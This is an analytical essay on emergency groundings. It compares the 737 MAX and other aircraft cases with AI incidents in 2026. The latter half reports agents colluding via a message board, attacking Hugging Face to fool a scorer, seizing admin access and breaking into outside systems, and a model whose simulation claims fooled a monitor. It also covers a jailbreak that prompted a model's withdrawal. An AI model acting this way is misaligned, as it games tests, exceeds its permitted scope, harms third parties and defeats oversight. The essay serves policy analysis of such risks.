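By March 12, authorities in Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Malaysia, Mongolia, Oman and Singapore had also grounded the MAX, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee. Airlines in Brazil, India, Norway, South Africa, South Korea and Turkey had stopped flying it. At 6:10 that evening, the FAA's acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, said a review of the available data "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft". Yet the FAA later told FlightGlobal that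 another TARAM analysis, which staff had completed that day, supported the grounding.

Canada grounded the 737 MAX on March 13. It joined some 40 other countries and cited satellite tracking data that showed possible but unproven similarities between the two crashes, according to WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash*. The US order followed within hours. According to AIN (2019), the FAA was the last authority in the world still allowing the MAX to fly in its territory.

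Bahrami told the committee's staff what changed the FAA's mind. On the morning of March 13, Boeing asked for an urgent call and showed him that the two aircraft's flight paths, when overlaid, were similar. Boeing's investigator in Ethiopia had also found a flap actuator, the mechanism that moves the flaps on the wing, in the retracted position, and MCAS works only when the flaps are up. The FAA did not yet have the flight data recorder from the Ethiopian aircraft when Bahrami walked to Elwell's office and told him, "we need to ground the fleet."

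The FAA order covered the 737-8, which had crashed twice, and the longer 737-9, which had not crashed but had nearly identical design features. So the FAA acted on incomplete evidence, but only after it had a physical link between the two crashes.

One argument for waiting is that a regulator may ground safe aircraft if it acts because the public is alarmed or because other countries have grounded them. The second crash could have had an unrelated cause, and according to Elwell, the foreign authorities had not given the FAA any data that would justify action.

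But after the Lion Air crash, the FAA already knew that a single faulty sensor could set off a system that pilots might not be able to overcome, and that was what mattered for the decision about the fleet. At the 2019 hearing, its new administrator, Stephen Dickson, said that after the crash "we really didn't know what the root cause" was. He later wrote to the committee that the FAA had known that a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down. The two statements can be reconciled, since investigators still had to examine the maintenance and the crew's actions.

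By the FAA's figures, the chance of a second MCAS crash between early December and March 10 was only about 1%. When another nearly new MAX crashed soon after take-off, one possible explanation was that the estimate was badly wrong. That possibility alone seems enough to have justified grounding the MAX for a few days while investigators examined the wreckage, particularly as US airlines had only 74 of them.

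### Twenty months on the ground

Boeing changed the flight control software in four main ways, which a member of an independent review board described to the U.S. House of Representatives:

- MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, the system that includes MCAS switches off.
- The software keeps track of any adjustment the pilot makes while MCAS is active, and returns the stabiliser to that setting afterwards.
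- A limit on nose-down movement stops the automatic system from putting the aircraft beyond the pilot's control.
- The flight control computers check each other's stabiliser commands and disable the automatic function if they disagree.

The first change removes the reliance on one sensor. The third change protects the aircraft even if the first fails, so safety no longer depends on the pilots reacting within a few seconds.

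The board's members came from the FAA, NASA, the US Air Force and the Volpe Center, a government transport research centre, and none had worked on the MAX before. They flew the accident scenarios in Boeing's engineering simulator with the old and new software. Some of their recommendations had to be addressed before the aircraft could return to service. The board member said that nobody had pressed them to reach a particular conclusion or keep to a timetable.

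The FAA also required work unrelated to MCAS. During the grounding, engineers found bundles of wires too close together in about a dozen places. A short circuit there could have led to a loss of control, though this was unlikely. Boeing asked to leave the wires where they were, and the FAA refused. Inspectors also found rags, tools and other debris in about half of the roughly 400 undelivered aircraft they checked. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* lists the rerouted wires among the required design changes. It also lists a sensor test and a flight without passengers, both required for each aircraft before it returned to service.

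Boeing's position on training changed too. In January 2019 it had proposed that pilots moving from the previous 737 receive only the lowest level of training on MCAS, which meant reading about it. By the time the aircraft returned to service, pilots had to train in a simulator.

The FAA lifted its grounding order on November 18, 2020. Brazil cleared the aircraft later that month, and Canada and EASA did so in January 2021, after their own reviews. EASA's procedures let pilots cut power to the stall warning that shakes the control column if it went off by mistake, a step the FAA's procedures did not include. China did not approve the design changes until December 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023. By January 2020, most of a year before the FAA lifted its order, Boeing had estimated its costs at more than $18 billion.

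### The manufacturer's part in approving the design

The FAA delegates much of the checking of a new Boeing aircraft to selected Boeing employees, who approve work on its behalf under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. An FAA office in the Seattle area oversees them. The practical argument for this is strong, because Boeing has far more engineers than the FAA and they know the aircraft better. The danger is that these employees check work their employer wants finished.

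For MCAS, the arrangement failed partly because information did not reach the right people. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, found that the FAA had some knowledge of MCAS. But Boeing's information about it was fragmented and went to disconnected groups, who struggled to understand what the system could do.

Boeing completed its analysis of possible failures before it changed MCAS during flight testing, and did not redo the analysis afterwards. Boeing told the FAA in a December 2018 presentation that this did not violate any process. A draft FAA review in February 2019 also found that Boeing had complied with the rules. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee argued that if a compliant aircraft type could crash twice in five months, the rules were at fault.

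The committee went further and blamed regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is meant to oversee. DeFazio gave two examples at the hearing. Seven FAA specialists had asked Boeing to protect the MAX's rudder controls better against debris from a failed engine, and two levels of review had supported them, but by his count one manager had overruled 14 people. He also said the FAA had overruled a specialist who wanted the 787's lithium battery in a steel box with a vent to the outside. After battery failures grounded the 787, Boeing put the battery in such a box.

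Dickson replied that the process encourages disagreement, and that managers are also experts who sometimes have a broader view. Sam Graves, the committee's senior Republican, objected to calling the system broken and emphasised pilots and maintenance. Overruling a specialist isn't proof of regulatory capture, since specialists can be too cautious. The examples would be more convincing with a count of how often managers ruled against Boeing.

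Boeing also had access to the FAA's deliberations about whether the fleet could keep flying. One of its safety engineers observed all three meetings at which the FAA's review board considered the MCAS analysis. On February 13, 2019, an FAA manager met Boeing's chief engineer for the MAX to sign a schedule for the fix. Yet Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee he did not know the details of the analysis. The committee could not establish which senior officials did, because the FAA would not say.

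A regulator has another reason to hesitate before withdrawing a product it approved. By grounding the MAX, the FAA would be admitting that it had approved an unsafe design. An accident investigator that doesn't approve aircraft, such as the NTSB, can more easily call a design unsafe, but the NTSB can only recommend a grounding.

### Five other cases

Regulators have acted on very different amounts of evidence. In the table, the entry on cause describes what officials knew when they acted.

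| Aircraft | Trigger | Cause known? | Aircraft affected | Duration | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10 (1979) | An engine and its pylon tore off at take-off in Chicago; 273 people died | In part: inspectors were finding damaged pylons | 138 in the US | 37 days | Pylon inspections and a ban on a damaging maintenance method |
| 787 (January 2013) | Two battery failures in nine days | No | About 50 worldwide | About three months | Better insulation and a steel battery box with a vent to the outside |
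| 737 MAX 9 (January 2024) | A panel blew out of the cabin wall in flight | No, but the faulty part was obvious | 171 | About three weeks | Inspection of the panels and their bolts |
| MD-11 (November 2025) | An engine and its pylon broke away at take-off | No | 109 in the US, then 167 with related types | No end date in the order; UPS has since retired its MD-11s | Inspection by a method the FAA approves, and any repairs |
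| A320 family (November 2025) | One uncommanded pitch-down; nobody died | Suspected | About 6,000 worldwide | Hours for most aircraft | Return to earlier software, or different hardware |

A regulator can ground an aircraft type without knowing the cause of a fault, and can lift the grounding without knowing it either if engineers can contain the consequences. The FAA allowed the 787 to fly again in April 2013, but the NTSB did not complete its investigation until November 2014. Before flights resumed, Boeing had made a battery fire less likely and ensured that any fire would stay inside the battery's box and that the smoke would leave the aircraft.

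Inspectors could quickly separate safe MAX 9s from unsafe ones because they knew which panel to look at and could easily recognise a correctly bolted one. For the MD-11, the FAA first had to decide what mechanics should look for and how. The length of a grounding seems to depend less on how serious the accident was than on whether someone can devise a check or a barrier.

### Going back to earlier software

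The A320 order covered far more aircraft than the others and ended soonest. After the JetBlue incident, Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight control computer, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025). Radiation can change a single bit in a computer's memory, turning a 0 into a 1. Airbus concluded that returning to the previous software version would remove the risk, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes*.

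In an email discussion, *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall*, one engineer asked how changing the software could fix a problem caused by radiation. Another suggested that a condition in the new program might be more sensitive to a changed bit than anything in the older versions. Airlines did not need to settle this question before acting. The older software's years of flying without the problem were a better reason to trust it than any new explanation.

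About 1,000 older aircraft needed more than a simple update in the cockpit (Kammel and Philip, 2025, *Airbus Warns A320 Fleet Needs Software Fix After Incident*). By December 1, three days after the order, Airbus reported that fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting for the fix.

Reverting to older software has its own risk, because an update usually exists for a reason. A report cited in the email discussion linked the faulty A320 software to a change meant to protect against loss of control in flight. An airline that removed the update would also lose that protection. Reverting made sense if the old software's weakness was rare and familiar to pilots, but someone had to weigh that weakness against the new fault. An AI developer has to make the same comparison before replacing a faulty model with its predecessor.

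Boeing could not have done the same with the MAX. MCAS had been in the aircraft since it entered service, so there was no earlier version to return to. Boeing had added MCAS to meet handling requirements, and switching it off would have left a design that the FAA had not approved. The choice was between grounding the fleet and trusting the pilots to handle a malfunction.

### False alarms

None of the groundings in the table looks like a clear false alarm, but that is weak evidence that regulators rarely make mistakes. The table leaves out the many cases in which they let aircraft fly and nothing happened. A grounding can also prevent the accident that would have shown it was necessary. Even a justified order stops sound aircraft along with faulty ones until inspectors can tell them apart.

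The MAX figures help show how much certainty a regulator should demand. The FAA's estimate works out at about 190 deaths per crash. Under the FAA's assumption about pilots, the expected toll before the fix was about five deaths. If half of crews failed to recover, the expected toll was about 260. A regulator could reasonably disagree with airlines about whether five expected deaths justify grounding nearly 400 aircraft for eight months, but hardly anyone would defend letting them fly if the expected toll was 260. When one untested guess makes that much difference, the regulator should ground the aircraft until someone has tested the guess, or at least restrict how airlines use the aircraft.

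The disruption caused by a mistaken order also varies. If EASA had been wrong about the A320, airlines would have lost a few hours on most aircraft and flown with older software they already knew. A mistaken grounding of the MAX in December 2018 would have lasted until Boeing had redesigned MCAS or shown that ordinary crews could handle it. Regulators can therefore justify acting on weaker evidence when a safe earlier version is available, and they can limit the disruption from a false alarm by starting with the narrowest order that removes the danger.

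## Recognising an unsafe condition in a deployed model

The nearest AI equivalent to the two MAX crashes is a series of break-ins in 2026, when models made by OpenAI and Anthropic got into the computers of outside organisations during security tests. The developers had told the models to attack practice targets, but nobody had told them to attack those organisations, and no hostile person was directing them.

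### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, and the other was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and did not plan to release. OpenAI ran many copies of the models as agents, which used software tools to work through tasks without a person approving every step.

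OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the research model and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. (Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another research organisation.)

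Many of the agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer instead, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They already knew how to generate the correct answers but held back because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not built that check. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined in to help the others.

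OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the test. On June 27, an alert led them to discover that the agents were using a message board, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On July 5, they found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. The staff took the service offline, tightened some controls and resumed testing on July 7. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI didn't connect the break-in to its test until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

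When OpenAI reviewed the research model's training, it found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had increased as training went on, and that the model had sometimes earned rewards for them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded this was a failure of alignment (the model's tendency to behave as its developer intends) as much as a failure of security.

### Anthropic's four incidents

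OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases, and the company disclosed a fourth in September. A contractor had built the exercise in all four cases. Each time, the instructions told the model, a version of Claude, that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

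Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target in its exercise. It recognised that the company was real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company but stopped when it realised that the company was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

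Anthropic changed its explanation within weeks. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been misinformed about their surroundings. In its September assessment, Anthropic also blamed the models, finding that they had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation, but other copies shown the same evidence without the earlier steps were much more likely to think the systems were real. When researchers edited the record to make a simulation less plausible, Mythos 5 behaved much the same until the evidence against a simulation was unambiguous.

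The July account might have led a regulator to order the contractor to fix its network and leave the models alone, which another incident suggests would have been a mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where it took unauthorised actions.

The defects in the two companies' cases compare as follows.

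| Where the defect lay | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Training had rewarded some cheating and probing; agents recruited one another | Models pressed on despite signs that targets were real, to differing degrees |
| Safeguards | Reduced on purpose, to measure full ability | Off on purpose, for the same reason |
| Test set-up | Impossible tasks; a shared service gave agents a way to communicate and get online | Internet left on by mistake; no limits on where to look |
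| Supervision | Staff saw warnings and let testing continue | Nobody noticed until Anthropic searched old records |

The company's conduct is a separate matter that courts can decide later. California sued OpenAI in November, and the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

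### Applying the FAA's test

The FAA looks for an unsafe condition that other products of the same type design are likely to share. All of these incidents happened in testing, but that doesn't rule out a finding about products in use. For example, the FAA grounded customers' Elixirs after a crash on a production test flight.

OpenAI's research model was plainly unsafe as OpenAI was running it, but it had no customers. A power limited to deployed models would have covered GPT-5.6 Sol but missed the research model, which was responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI defends Sol on the grounds that customers use it with protections that the test left out. In preliminary experiments, the company's standard instructions and surrounding software could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions before they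 happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous steps.

The hundredfold reduction is more reassuring if the starting rate was low. If a model attacked infrastructure in half of such tests, it would still do so in one test out of 200 after the reduction. However, few customers ask a model to spend hours on impossible hacking problems.

The evidence about Mythos 5 is stronger. Anthropic rebuilt the scenario in simulation and counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs, while its successors, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs. Fable 5, the version on general release, has the same weights as Mythos 5.

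Fable 5 had classifiers as a further barrier, and Anthropic found that they would have blocked the three incidents disclosed in July. The public's safety therefore depended on those classifiers, much as the safety of MAX passengers had depended on pilots, although Anthropic at least tested the classifiers against the actual incidents. A regulator could reasonably have found it unsafe to use Mythos 5 without safeguards for hacking tasks on any machine that might reach the internet. That finding would have justified restricting how Anthropic, its contractors and its approved customers used Mythos 5, but not withdrawing Fable 5 from everyone.

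### What counts as the same type design

An aircraft's type certificate establishes which products share a design, but a regulator could use at least four different definitions of a shared design for AI models.

The narrowest way to define the affected model is by its weights, but these are only part of what a customer uses. *Beyond Training* points out that a modest model can become a powerful agent once someone connects it to tools and a lasting memory. An order that names only the weights could therefore needlessly cover well-protected uses and miss the tools that make a model dangerous.

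A wider boundary includes fine-tuned versions, made by training an existing model further. OpenAI used this boundary for its research model, stopping all use of the model and its derivatives by July 25. Fine-tuned versions can inherit a hazard, but further training can also add one. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of Anthropic's production models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs.

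Even two candidates for the same product can differ. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure when a task had a legitimate obstacle. Employees found the version without the exercises more usable, and its safety results were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. If a regulator had approved "Mythos 5" on the basis of the other version, customers would have learned little from that approval about the model they received.

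A regulator could also define the group more widely, as all models that share a training method. Anthropic's finding of biased reasoning in models going back to its Claude 4 series gives some support for this. But rates of unsafe behaviour vary too much for a shared method to justify a grounding by itself. In tests that tempted models to break out of a closed computer environment, Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70% of runs and Mythos 5.1 almost never did. OpenAI relied on this kind of difference when it disclosed that another internal model had regained administrator access to its systems on July 19. That model belonged to the same family as Astra, the company's next planned release, but OpenAI called it distinct because its later training was different.

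The last boundary is a safeguard that several models share. If a classifier fails, every model that relies on it loses that protection, even if the models have different weights. The jailbreak at issue when the US government acted against Fable 5 in June raises this kind of problem. In aviation, the FAA can address the equivalent problem with an airworthiness directive that covers an appliance installed in many types of aircraft.

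The most workable rule is probably for an order to name the weights and conditions of use it covers, and to extend to related models only after they have been tested. Anthropic ran the same scenarios on eight models. A developer can run a few hundred simulations quickly, whereas the equivalent for aircraft would be inspecting thousands of engine mounts. A shared training method or ancestor would be a good reason to require those tests at once.

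### No approved design, no flight hours, no NTSB

Aviation authorities start with a documented product. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes the aircraft software standard DO-178C, which requires developers to document and trace their work throughout the software's life so that authorities can audit it. Nobody can trace an AI model's behaviour to a line in a specification in this way. Anthropic searched its training data for the cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and did not find a single cause.

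An emergency order can be justified even when an aircraft matches its approved design, as the 737 MAX did, because the design itself may be unsafe. The approval process still gives a regulator a level of risk that officials have already accepted and an earlier configuration known to meet it. Without these, someone who finds that a model misbehaves in one test out of a thousand has no agreed way to decide whether that is too often.

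Regulators also lack the equivalent of flight hours. Anthropic's figures show how much depends on what is being counted:

- Six of the 141,006 test runs it first reviewed involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500.
- It later searched about 481 million records, including training exercises that had nothing to do with hacking, and found four incidents, or one in 120 million.
- In the simulated version of the scenario, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs.

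None of these is a rate per customer session. To estimate one, a regulator would need to know how often customers put a model in a comparable situation, which Anthropic says it does not know.

The third gap is independent investigation. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and the questions they had agreed on left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked, and whether the planned fixes were adequate. They could not run the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They had more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. But they found OpenAI's staff forthcoming, and the company extended their access when they pointed out gaps in the data.

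Developers' control over publication varies from one review to the next. Anthropic could have vetoed a review of its August risk report but made no redactions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). It did redact a later study of how much AI was speeding up its research, removing most of the evidence that the evaluators considered most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). For the break-ins, Anthropic has agreed to give METR records from outside the incident period and to let employees share confidential information.

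These arrangements are better than nothing, but they all depend on the developer's consent, whereas the NTSB can investigate a crash without Boeing's permission. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations into root causes and acknowledges that these could take weeks or months. An emergency order can't wait that long, and the 787 and MD-11 groundings showed that it doesn't need to. But until an investigation is complete, a regulator has to rely on the developer's explanation of why a fix should work.

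### What developers have to report

Three laws cover incident reporting by the largest AI developers. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline and largely follows California's definitions. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

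The definition in California's SB 53 is narrow. It covers stolen weights or loss of control if someone is hurt, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but later asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

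The European definition is broader than California's and includes serious harm to property. If a model deleted a company's backups, the incident might qualify in Europe but almost certainly would not in California. But the EU Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a developer could argue that it need not report an accident during a pre-release test.

SB 53 and the EU Act also use the computing power used in training to help decide which models they cover. *Beyond Training* notes that developers can make a model more capable without more training, for instance by having it attempt a problem many times. A dangerous product could therefore fall below the threshold.

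The larger weakness is that the laws focus mainly on harm that has already happened. Aircraft manufacturers must also report defects that could lead to a failure. A similar rule for AI developers would have required OpenAI to report in early July, when it found that its agents had taken over an internal service. A regulator could then have asked why testing was about to resume.

Reporting deadlines do not help if nobody notices the incident. The Opus 4.6 break-in happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. After its first search, Anthropic managed to reach two affected organisations, and neither had detected anything. Airlines report faults to the FAA separately from manufacturers, and AI needs something similar. In California, members of the public can report incidents, but cloud companies and large business customers have no duty to, even though they are better placed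 to see a pattern. Developers also need a duty to search for incidents, because Anthropic's voluntary search found more than would have come to light under any of these laws.

### An illustrative risk calculation

Suppose that a model has a one-in-ten-million chance of taking a serious harmful action in any session, and that people start 50 million sessions a day. Both numbers are invented for illustration. The expected number of harmful actions is:

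50,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 5 a day

That is about 1,825 harmful actions a year, from a fault that an ordinary user would almost certainly never encounter. If a fix takes two weeks, the expected number in that time is 70. The FAA makes the same kind of calculation with TARAM, its method for estimating fleet risk. Withdrawing the model would prevent one harmful action for every ten million sessions it cancelled. Most regulators would probably accept that if the typical harm were a death, but it is not worth the disruption if the typical harm is a lost folder.

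Heavy use also produces evidence quickly. If a model completes *n* independent sessions without a harmful action, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in ten million would take 30 million clean sessions, which this model would complete in about 14 hours. Reviewers already reason this way informally. METR (2026) judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour by Opus 4.6 to be "very low but not negligible", and based some of its confidence on weeks of public use without a major incident. But the method only works for harms that somebody would notice.

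It also fails if copies go wrong together. Suppose the same fault stays hidden until a popular program changes its behaviour, and 10,000 sessions then go wrong on the same day. If this happens once every 2,000 days on average, the long-run average is still five harmful actions a day.

| | Independent failures | Failures in clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | 5 a day | 5 a day |
| Typical day | About 5 | None |
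| Worst days | A dozen or so | 10,000 |
| Chance of a month with none | Practically zero | About 98.5% |

A month without failures would practically rule out independent failures at this rate, but would be almost no evidence against clustered ones. Each failure in a cluster may also do more damage, since 10,000 companies that lose their backups on the same day will compete for the same few specialists. The attack on Hugging Face is a reason to take clustering seriously. Of 533 agents already active on the message board when it began, more than 90% soon joined in. They had the same training and were reading the same messages, so their failures were far from independent.

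Severity is the other difficulty. An airliner crash can kill everyone on board and some people on the ground, which gives the FAA a rough upper limit. A model's worst action may have no clear limit. Suppose that nearly every harmful action costs $10,000, but that one in a million costs $100 billion. The average cost is then:

$10,000 + ($100 billion ÷ 1,000,000) = $110,000

The one-in-a-million case accounts for about 91% of the total. At five harmful actions a day, it would occur about once every 550 years, so nobody could estimate its likelihood from experience. If the worst case cost $1 trillion instead, the average would rise to about $1 million, so the result would depend mostly on someone's guess about an event that has never happened.

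A regulator can use this arithmetic for common, limited and independent harms, such as deleted files. For rare and potentially enormous harms, it would do better to ask whether the model could carry out the worst action and what would stop it.

### Are model hazards too vague to regulate?

One objection to an aviation-style test is that nobody can define an unsafe condition in a model, because "misaligned" can mean almost anything, whereas a cracked engine mount is a physical fact. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how far to trust its account of its own reasoning.

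But a regulator would not need to settle those questions. It could specify an action and a situation, then count how often a model takes that action. Anthropic's list of severely harmful actions is concrete enough for outsiders to apply. With 150 runs, the margin of error is about six percentage points for Mythos 5 and seven or eight for its two successors. The gap between 82% and 33% is too large to be due to chance, but the gap between 31% and 33% is well within the margin of error. Testers can measure abilities in a similar way, by counting how many set tasks a model completes.

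One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, itself an AI model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the package incident because it believed the claim in Mythos 5's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions, it flagged about half of them. A legal test should probably also rely on actions alone.

The reply has limits. Anthropic's automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the 82% figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. In every run where a model did something severely harmful, it had also stated that its surroundings or the people in them were fake, which was true because the runs were simulated. Nobody can be sure it would act the same way if it believed the targets were real, although the original incidents are a reason to worry. Testers also find only what they think to look for.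 Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise with mixed signs of reality and no permitted solution, and its pre-release checks gave no warning.

A failed test is much stronger evidence about a model's safety than a passed one. If a model repeatedly deletes backups under realistic conditions, the regulator can find an unsafe condition even if nobody can explain the behaviour. Passing every test shows only that the model is safe in the situations the testers thought of.

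## The 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States came close to grounding an AI model on June 12, 2026, when a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers worldwide. Officials had learned of a jailbreak that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The government had never used export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use, as Nolan reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Export controls are meant to keep American technology away from foreign adversaries, so they were poorly suited to a complaint about a product's safeguards.

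### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released the two models on June 9. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which draws on unnamed people on both sides, the company had told the government about the release several times and met no objection. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release after helping to test Fable 5, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

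On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 into giving information about cyberattacks that its safeguards should have blocked. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative, because a source told Politico that the government had asked the company for feedback on the model.

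Friday, June 12, went as follows, in Eastern time:

- Early in the day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, by an administration official's account.
- At 1 p.m., by an Anthropic source's account, the government called and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller cited a "national security threat" but gave no details.
- At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick.
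- By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

The two accounts of the hours before the letter can both be true. Officials may well have spent all morning asking for a withdrawal without describing a threat that Anthropic found convincing.

### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", inside or outside the United States, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The term covers everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. He did not order Anthropic to switch off either model, and American customers could legally have gone on using Fable 5.

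Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An internet address gives a user's rough location but not their citizenship, so it could not distinguish a citizen from a foreign student next door. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for all users, including those who reached them through cloud companies.

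The withdrawal probably didn't surprise officials, who by Anthropic's account had demanded a complete one that same afternoon. But using export controls also barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from the models while the company was trying to fix them, which a plain withdrawal order would not have done. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that export controls on a model could shut out some of the people needed to solve the government's problem. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees two weeks later, but only for Mythos 5.

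### The "is informed" letter

The letter was what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses such letters to tell one company, in private, that a particular transaction now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, without the public notice and comment that a new rule would normally need.

Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment to stop sales to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the letters as often preceding broader, public restrictions. Speed and secrecy make sense there because a suspect buyer who hears of the restriction can find another supplier or set up a front company. Lutnick used the same tool against every foreign person, and Just Security called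 that breadth unprecedented.

He relied on two provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The first, 15 CFR 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses and users in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The essay finds this an odd basis for an order that also restricted access by Canadians and Danes. The second, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties later asked whether Commerce had carried out the interagency and public notice process that they understood the Act to require.

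A more basic doubt is whether using a hosted model counts as an export. The "deemed export" rule treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But people who use Fable 5 receive only answers to their prompts, not the weights or the code. The bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

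Commerce's best reply is probably that people can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese developers do this. The Harvard Law Review essay counters by comparing distillation to reverse engineering software, since the deemed export rule doesn't cover finished programs even though a skilled person can sometimes recover their source code. Rozenshtein also suggests that some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. That might support a ban on those answers, but Lutnick restricted the models themselves.

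Rozenshtein considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face, while the Harvard Law Review essay called it novel and uncertain. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raised the practical objection that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. Fable 5 had one in the servers it ran on, but Anthropic had no way to sort users by nationality. An order about a defective product wouldn't have required Anthropic to do that.

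### What was on paper

The government did not publish the letter, so lawyers spent the first few days guessing at its legal basis. Just Security and Rozenshtein both correctly identified the Export Control Reform Act. But Just Security described the power as a means of stopping weapons of mass destruction, while Lutnick had relied on the rule about military intelligence. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16.

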